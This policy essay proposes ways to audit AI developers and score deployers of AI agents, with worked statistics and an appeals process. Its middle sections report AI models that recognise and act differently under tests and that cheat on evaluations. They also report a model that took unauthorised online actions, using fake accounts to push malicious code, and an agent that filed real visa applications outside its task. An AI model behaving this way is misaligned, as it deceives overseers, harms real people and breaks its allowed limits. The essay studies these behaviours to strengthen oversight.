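The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audit as a way to make companies show that their risk management processes work as intended. Large developers must publish a framework and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what the framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk much as California's law does, as a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. An audit limited to these risks would miss a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to one person at a time.

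Companies write their own safety frameworks, so a company that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises a lot. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws set few standards for what safety policies must contain. The Illinois audits should help show whether a company follows its framework, but a buyer could not tell from two clean audits which company is safer.

DLA Piper (2026) writes that the auditor must be independent, have suitable experience, get access to all necessary materials, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Those rules are reasonable for material as valuable as model weights, but a developer could also use them to slow down an unwelcome inquiry. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason.

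LegiScan's summary mentions requirements for access to the audit results and for reporting, keeping and publishing them, but it mentions no way to dispute a finding. Under the audit proposal, the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections would go into the final record where appropriate. An arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes.

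This would give companies a better chance to correct errors than most carriers have had, since they would see the draft before anyone could act on it. But, as with DataQs, nobody would have a reason to report errors in the company's favour, so a second auditor would have to repeat some of the work to find them.

Other governments are considering similar rules. Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verification organisations. Under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, the government would license and oversee such organisations, and large developers would hire them.

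### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it. This is true even if the fee is the same whatever the result, because the auditor may hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

Several safeguards proposed for AI audits already exist in financial auditing. Audit firms would disclose their financial ties and keep consulting separate from audits. People who moved between an AI company and an audit firm would have to wait before working on that company's audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A supervisory body, modelled on the one the United States set up for accountants after the Enron scandal, would inspect the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation.

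Some of these safeguards are hard to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, an auditor is often considered too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, all paying the same fee, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and ten to stay within 10%, and there may not be that many to audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may need to be higher for AI, though firms could also stay below it by taking on other kinds of work.

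Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies also own shares in them. The proposal would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, while specialists on the team would only have to disclose theirs. This seems a fair compromise while experts are scarce, provided the lead auditor actually directs the work. Otherwise, a former employee who owns shares in the company could do most of the audit, and the lead auditor would only sign it.

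A more thorough remedy is to stop companies from paying their auditors directly, which is a condition of AAL-3 in the proposal. A regulator could, for example, collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but Illinois has since passed a law under which developers hire their own auditors. Federal licensing under the draft bill could keep out incompetent firms, but developers would still pay their auditors directly.

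Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain business if audits became compulsory. This is another reason to have people from outside the AI and auditing industries on the supervisory body's board, as the proposal recommends. It is not a reason to dismiss the proposal, which would also impose strict rules on those organisations.

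### How developers can get better test results

A developer can improve its results without changing its product by testing several versions and publishing only the best score. The clearest measurements come from Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking where users type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

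In a simulation, testing ten versions raised a company's best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a model with a 100-point lead should win

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 64%

of its votes against the lower-ranked model. Some of the simulated gain could reflect real differences between versions. But the researchers also entered several models on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even if its versions were identical or nearly so.

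The Arena measures which answers people like, but the same trick would work on a safety test. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which gives a harmful answer to 10% of dangerous prompts, and tests each version on a different random set of 100 prompts. Through luck alone, the best version will usually give only five or six harmful answers. The developer could then publish a failure rate of about 6% without falsifying any number. A retest of that version on new prompts would probably give a rate of about 10%.

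FMCSA does not let a carrier choose which inspections count. Auditors of AI companies could approximate this rule by asking for every test result, including those for versions the company abandoned. An AAL-2 audit should detect selective reporting, because the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. The findings about Arena describe its policy in early 2025. Under the January 2026 proposals, auditors would go further than a ranking like Arena's by setting their questions and criteria before they see any results.

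Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may fit the format and topics popular on Chatbot Arena too closely. A model trained this way for a safety test might refuse the well-known dangerous prompts but answer the same questions when they are worded differently. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test material without permission. Auditors could also hide distinctive text in the material to help them detect later whether a model was trained on it.

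Finally, a developer can decide not to submit a model at all if the test is voluntary. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time the company had bypassed the institute. This does not show that Anthropic expected a bad result, and AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. But even a company that usually cooperates can leave a gap in the testing record.

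### When a model recognises the test

A test can also mislead when the model suspects it is being tested. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research.

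A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and neither proves that it changed its behaviour. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, which counts only cases where the model's internal activity links the belief that it is in a test to a choice it makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that this happened in 43% of Anthropic's own test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. A scorer would most need to know whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and by how much, but according to the post, Anthropic says little about this.

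Neo Research found that two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

The effect on a score depends on how differently the model behaves when it recognises a test. If r is the share of test runs in which it does, the measured rate of harmful actions is

r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

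Here is an invented comparison of two models that recognise a test 96% of the time:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions when it recognises a test | 0% | 2% |
| Harmful actions when it does not | 10% | 2% |
| Measured rate in the test | 0.4% | 2% |
| Rate in real use, if it never suspects a test there | 10% | 2% |

Model A looks five times as safe as model B in the test but is five times as dangerous in real use. More runs of the same test would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. A tester could look only at the runs in which model A did not mention a test, but 1,000 runs would contain only about 40 of these. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

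A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the AISI hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. In nine of 43 runs, these actions affected real people and organisations. In one case, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

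AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar problems in models from other companies, though these were most prominent in Mythos 5.

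Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. A score based only on the number of attacks would improve in either case.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 had thought that real people were simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model knew it was in a test. For example, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

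A related problem is that models can cheat on tests of what they can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A model that finds a flaw in a hacking exercise may appear to have solved it, and so look more capable than it is. A scorer could notice this by reading the transcripts, but not by only counting completed exercises.

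More realistic tests would help, though testers would have to keep improving them as models got better at recognising when they were being tested. Auditors could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary use. If the model often took a certain harmful action in ordinary use but never in tests, auditors would know not to trust the test result. The logs contain customers' private conversations, so auditors would probably have to do this work inside the company's systems.

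## A scoring procedure for AI, worked through

The procedure below is a new, untested proposal for scoring companies that deploy AI agents. It scores deployers because there are enough of them to compare and because, like carriers, they decide how and where the system runs. It assumes that a public body, here called the scorer, has the legal power to register deployers and inspect their logs. The example uses invented figures for three invented companies, all of which run agents that fill in and send official forms, such as visa applications, for customers. Companies A and C are small, and B is large.

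### Fixing who is scored

The scorer would first give each deployer a permanent number for each kind of task its agents do, because FMCSA lost track of carriers that re-registered under new numbers. A deployer keeps its number if it renames the agent or replaces the model, and the record shows the date of the change. A new company inherits an old one's record if the same people control both, or if it takes over most of the old company's system and customers. A buyer who brings in new managers can apply to start a new record.

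Victims also need to know whose agent they are dealing with. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, calls for more reliable attribution of agents. One way to do this would be to require each agent to show its deployer's number when it uses someone else's website. Malicious deployers would hide the number, but the requirement would still help because most deployers are not malicious.

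Most of the cost would come from checking who owns each company and collecting notices of model changes. A deployer could fairly object that incidents caused by last year's model are weak evidence about this year's, so the scorer would give the old record half weight after a model change. That fraction is a guess until there is data to test it.

### Defining events and checking exposure

Inspectors in different states record the same truck defect differently, so the scorer would publish its definitions before the scoring period begins. It would have to write them itself. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident, and in October 2026, Matias and Zhang wrote in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards existed.

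For these agents, an incident is an unauthorised action that reaches an outside person or system. If something stops the action first, it is a near miss. Repeated actions caused by one fault count as one incident until the deployer learns of the fault.

A deployer's self-reported near misses would go into a separate file that the scorer cannot use. Aviation has a similar arrangement. According to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a vendor's newsletter, pilots' reports go to NASA rather than the aviation regulator, NASA removes the names, and people who file qualifying reports are protected from penalties. But a deployer could pass off a real incident as a near miss, so auditors would have to check the file for misclassified cases.

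Carriers supply their own mileage, which makes it easy to overstate. The scorer would count only sessions in which an agent could act on an outside system, and would check the deployer's logs against the model supplier's bills. This would take some staff time at both companies, but the estimated incident rate depends heavily on the session count. In the calculation below, B's estimated rate is 2.83 incidents per million sessions, and it would fall to 1.55 if B claimed twice as many sessions as it had. The scorer would compare deployers only on the same kind of task.

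### Separating facts, severity and blame

For years, FMCSA counted a crash the same way whether or not the truck caused it. To avoid this, the scorer would record separately what happened, how bad it was and who could have prevented it. A deployer could then challenge one finding without reopening the others.

Trout and colleagues list what a record of the facts could contain, including the model and product version, the organisations affected, the estimated losses and the log of the agent's actions. They also warn that agents often fail silently, continuing to produce plausible but incorrect work. So a deployer can have a clean record because nobody has noticed its agent's mistakes.

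For severity, it helps to distinguish a failure from the harm that follows. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write expected loss as

P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity of the harm

The middle term depends on controls such as human approval and a fast way to stop the agent, which are largely up to the deployer. The scorer should count incidents for the rate and describe each severe one separately, rather than multiply the three terms into one number. Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software error. They assume a 90% chance of harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, and conclude that the chance of failure was about 98%. But they worked backwards from a single event that had already happened,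 so we learn almost nothing from the result about how likely the failure was beforehand.

An incident would count against a deployer if the deployer's own controls could have prevented it. Deployers will often blame the model, so the model's developer would have to file its own account of the incident. Matias and Zhang likewise want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. Requiring the developer's account would make each case slower and more expensive, and blame would still be hard to assign in some cases.

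### Estimating the rate

SMS percentiles have no margin of error. The scorer would add one and use empirical Bayes estimation to pull scores based on little data towards the average.

Suppose a deployer's true rate is λ incidents per million sessions. If incidents happen independently, the probability of k incidents in n million sessions is proportional to

λ^k × e^(−nλ)

The scorer also needs a starting assumption, or prior, about how much rates vary among similar deployers. Here it is a curve proportional to

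λ^3 × e^(−2λ)

This prior has an average of 2 and carries as much weight as a record of 4 incidents in 2 million sessions. Multiplying the two expressions gives

λ^(3 + k) × e^(−(2 + n)λ)

A curve of the form λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ) has an average of a ÷ b. The estimated rate is therefore

(4 + incidents) ÷ (2 + millions of sessions)

| Deployer | Incidents | Sessions | Raw rate per million | Estimated rate | 90% interval | Chance the true rate is above 2 |
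|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 million | 0 | 1.90 | 0.65 to 3.69 | 40% |
| C | 1 | 0.1 million | 10 | 2.38 | 0.94 to 4.36 | 59% |
| B | 30 | 10 million | 3 | 2.83 | 2.08 to 3.68 | 97% |

C has by far the worst raw rate, but B has the worst estimate. C's own record gets only 5% of the weight in its estimate (0.1 ÷ 2.1) and the average gets the rest, whereas B's record gets 83%. A's clean record is also weak evidence. Before seeing any of A's data, the scorer put the chance that its rate was above 2 at 43%, and 100,000 sessions without an incident lower that only to 40%.

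The 4 and the 2 would come from audits of similar deployers. Suppose auditors check many deployers with a million sessions each and find that their rates have an average of 2 and a variance of 3. Chance alone would produce a variance of 2, because the variance of a random count equals its average. That leaves 1 for real differences between deployers. The 4 is the average squared divided by this remainder (2² ÷ 1), and the 2 is the average divided by the remainder (2 ÷ 1).

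Existing public data cannot replace these audits. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of events involving agents, but they say one cannot estimate failure rates from the collection. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 25 of 30 deployed agents had no published internal safety results.

The choice of prior can change which deployer looks worst. With a prior worth only 1 incident in 0.5 million sessions, C's estimate would be 3.33 and B's 2.95, so C would look worse. The scorer would therefore not rank deployers by their estimates. It would flag a deployer only if the chance that its rate is above the limit exceeds 80%, a level the National Academies panel gave as an example for carriers. With a limit of 2, the scorer would flag only B under either prior, since C's chance of exceeding the limit is 66% under the weaker one.

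B's interval is probably too narrow, because incidents are not fully independent. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one bad update could cause many incidents at once. If B's 30 incidents came in ten clusters of three, the standard error of its raw rate would be 0.95 instead of 0.55. The scorer would have to widen the interval when incidents share a cause, even if it counts them separately.

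The same formula applies to a change of model. If B switched models, its existing record would count at half weight, as 15 incidents in 5 million sessions. Its score would be less certain, with an estimate of 2.71 and an interval of 1.78 to 3.81, but there would still be an 88% chance that B was above the limit.

### Incidents that nobody reports

All of this assumes the scorer knows about every incident. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a count of 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It calls such figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and legal reporting thresholds are high. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that companies now decide what, when and how to report.

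If only a share s of incidents reaches the scorer, the estimate becomes

(4 + reported incidents) ÷ (2 + s × millions of sessions)

| Deployer | If every incident is reported | If half are reported |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.90 (0.65 to 3.69) | 1.95 (0.67 to 3.78) |
| C | 2.38 (0.94 to 4.36) | 2.44 (0.96 to 4.47) |
| B | 2.83 (2.08 to 3.68) | 4.86 (3.57 to 6.30) |

If the scorer knows only that between half and all of incidents are reported, B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.08 to 6.30. More sessions would narrow the interval for each assumed share, but not the gap between the estimates for half and full reporting. Under-reporting barely changes the estimates for A and C, which come mostly from the prior.

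The scorer can estimate the share of incidents that B reports by looking for incidents in other sources, such as customer complaints. Suppose an auditor finds 20 of B's incidents this way, and B had reported 15 of them. B's reporting share is then about 75%, its estimated rate is 3.58, and the interval is 2.63 to 4.65. But with only 20 cases, the share could easily be anywhere from 57% to 87%. The 75% estimate is also likely to be too high, because customers and companies tend to notice the same obvious incidents and miss the same silent ones.

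### Random audits

Errors that make a carrier look better are seldom corrected through DataQs, because carriers don't report them. To find errors that favor AI deployers, the scorer would audit the logs of a fifth of deployers, chosen at random, each year. With 500 deployers and a cost of $30,000 per audit, this would cost $3 million a year, or an average of $6,000 per deployer.

That money would be better spent on first reading sessions that ended in a complaint, a cancelled form or an action outside the agent's permissions, and then reading a small random sample of the rest to look for failures that left no such signs. At a rate of 3 incidents per million sessions, an auditor who read 10,000 of B's sessions at random would have only a 3% chance of finding one.

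Customers could reasonably object to strangers reading their visa applications, so auditors would have to work inside the deployer's systems and see names only where a case depends on them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. However, those audits would not normally cover a deployer's logs.

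### When hiding an incident pays

A deployer that cares only about money will hide an incident if

gain from hiding it > chance of detection × penalty

The penalty here is everything the deployer loses if caught, including the gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition, with an extra term for the cost of preparing each kind of report, and argues that randomly checking only some reports can be enough to discourage cheating.

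Suppose C would lose a $180,000 contract and spend $20,000 on an investigation if it reported its incident, so it gains $200,000 by hiding it. If there is a 10% chance that an outsider will report the incident, the penalty has to be at least $2 million to make hiding unprofitable. Now add the random audits. C has a 20% chance of an audit, and an audit finds a hidden incident 70% of the time. The total chance of detection is

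1 − (0.90 × 0.86) = 22.6%

and the necessary penalty falls to about $885,000. C would lose the original $200,000 if it were caught, so the fine itself would have to be about $685,000. A small company may not be able to pay that, and the threat of a fine means little to an owner who plans to close the company anyway.

It may therefore be easier to reduce the gain from hiding an incident. The 80% rule helps, because C's first incident does not get it flagged. A second wouldn't either, because it would raise the chance that C's rate is above the limit to only 75%. A third would raise that chance to 87% and get C flagged, so C would most want to hide the third.

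*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), which models banks' reports of suspected money laundering, similarly finds that truthful reporting depends on whether the reward for accuracy exceeds the costs of reporting. The model assumes that the truth comes out at the same rate whatever a bank reports. This assumption is less likely to hold for AI, because a deployer that doesn't report may also control the only logs.

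US policy has recently changed both sides of the inequality. In October 2026, the White House task force told AI companies that they had to disclose incidents, but *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that its statement specified no penalties. In November, the task force urged federal agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, for at least 12 months (Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*). This reduces the legal risk of reporting an incident but does not make a hidden one easier to find.

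### Publishing only what the evidence supports

Brokers treated a warning triangle on FMCSA's website as a verdict on the carrier, so the scorer would publish one of three plain findings: above the limit, below the limit, or not enough evidence. The scorer would find a deployer below the limit if the chance that its rate exceeds 2 were less than 20%. It would also publish the interval, the number of sessions and the estimated reporting share. The limit is fixed, so a competitor's improvement could not worsen a deployer's finding.

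The scorer would place B above the limit but would have too little evidence to place A or C. If A had no incidents, it would need about 760,000 sessions in total before the scorer could place it below the limit.

This is hard on careful new companies, because buyers may avoid them just as brokers avoid unrated carriers. But ranking them would hide the uncertainty. The National Academies panel mentioned the option of publishing a range for each carrier's rank, and for deployers as small as A and C, that range would probably cover most of the list. A voluntary audit could give such companies other evidence to show buyers.

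### Testing the score before attaching penalties

FMCSA proposed using roadside data to declare carriers unfit while experts were still disputing what the data could predict. The AI scorer would instead start by using its findings only to decide whom to audit. After a year, it would compare the rate of new incidents among flagged deployers with the rate among the others, counting only incidents that outsiders can detect. It would also check whether deployers with an estimated rate of about 3 incidents per million sessions went on to have about that many.

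Suppose the true rates are 3 incidents per million sessions for flagged deployers and 1.5 for the rest. With 10 million sessions in each group, the test would have about a 60% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 20 million, it would have almost a 90% chance. Clustered incidents would lower both percentages.

Extra audits might make the flagged deployers safer and so hide the difference. To avoid this, the scorer could exempt a random half of the mildly flagged deployers from the extra audits for the first year. Some of them will cause harm that an audit might have prevented. This is a serious drawback, so the scorer should never exempt a deployer that has had a severe incident, and regulators could still use their ordinary powers against any company. Many deployers will have changed models by the end of the test, so the scorer would have to repeat the test regularly.

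### How a deployer would appeal

Until 2026, the officer who wrote a violation could decide a carrier's challenge to it, and the challenge could take many months. This path separates the two roles and sets a limit for each stage:

| Stage | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 days after a report arrives | The deployer, the developer and the person who reported the incident receive the record and its effect on the score |
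| Evidence | 14 days after notice | Each side hands over the relevant logs and messages |
| Challenge | 30 days after notice | Any of them can dispute the facts, the severity or the blame |
| First decision | 21 days after the challenge | A reviewer who did not write the record decides |
| Appeal | 30 days to file, then 45 days to decide | Three people from outside the scorer's organisation make the final decision |

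**Evidence.** A right to see evidence is of little use if the logs are gone. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* describes SAFE, a proposed framework for reporting agent incidents. More than 120 organisations support SAFE, which is unrelated to the trucking bill of the same name. It would require companies to preserve nine kinds of evidence, including prompts, the agent's actions, its permissions and any human approvals. TinyFish warns that an event that leaves none of the listed evidence may go unrecognised, so the scorer would also accept evidence from victims. If a deployer has lost logs it had a duty to keep, the reviewer can assume that the logs would have supported the complaint. Otherwise, if the evidence is evenly balanced, the incident does not count.

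**Reasons.** Every decision names the reviewer, lists the evidence and explains why the losing argument failed.

A disputed incident cannot change the published finding until the first decision, which comes at most 56 days after the report. The scorer can still use it privately to choose whom to audit. After the first decision, the website shows the estimate both with and without the incident until the appeal ends. If the scorer misses a deadline, the incident does not count toward the score until the scorer decides. If the deployer misses one, the reviewer decides on the evidence available. Some deployers will file weak challenges to delay a finding, but that is less harmful than publishing a false finding that drives away customers.

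Anyone an agent has affected can add a record, and can appeal if the scorer rejects it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Hugging Face disclosed its break-in five days before OpenAI revealed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A system that accepted reports only from developers and deployers would have had no record of the incident during those five days.

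**Security.** A sealed file holds any details that could help an attacker. The reviewers and one cleared representative of each party can read it. In the public version, the scorer states that it has withheld something and when it will reconsider publishing it. A sealed fact can count against a deployer only if the deployer's representative has had a chance to answer it. This would be slow and expensive for a small company, so the scorer would have to pay for the company's representative.

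### One disputed incident

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed real US visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised.

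Suppose C's agent did the same thing to a consulate while C was rehearsing a new version, and the consulate found the 20 applications and filed 20 reports. If all 20 reports counted, C's estimated rate would be 24 ÷ 2.1, or 11.4 per million, and the scorer would be almost certain that C was above the limit.

C receives notice on day 5 and challenges the reports on day 25. It argues that a rehearsal should not count, that one fault caused all 20 applications, and that the developer's model was to blame for ignoring its instructions. C hands over its prompts and the agent's permissions, and the consulate provides its server records. A weakness in the consulate's form let the agent submit it automatically, so the details of that weakness stay in the sealed file until the consulate has fixed it.

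The reviewer decides on day 46. The rehearsal counts because the applications reached a real consulate, and C's 100,000 sessions already include its rehearsals. GovAI also recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during testing and internal use. C could have blocked the agent's access to the live website, so the incident counts against C, and the developer gets an entry in its own file. The reviewer rates the severity as low because the consulate processed nothing, but counts two incidents because C had three months after the May application to find the fault. C's estimate is now 2.86, with a 75% chance of being above the limit.

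C no longer risks an immediate flag, but one more incident would trigger one, so it appeals on day 60. The panel finds that neither the consulate nor C's own monitoring had alerted C to the May application. Under the published rule, a fault counts once until the deployer learns of it, so on day 105 the panel reduces the count to one. C's estimate falls to 2.38, and its published finding is still "not enough evidence".

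The consulate could fairly complain that the rule rewards C for not watching its agent. The panel cannot change the rule during a case, but it records the three-month delay, and the scorer adds C to the next round of audits.
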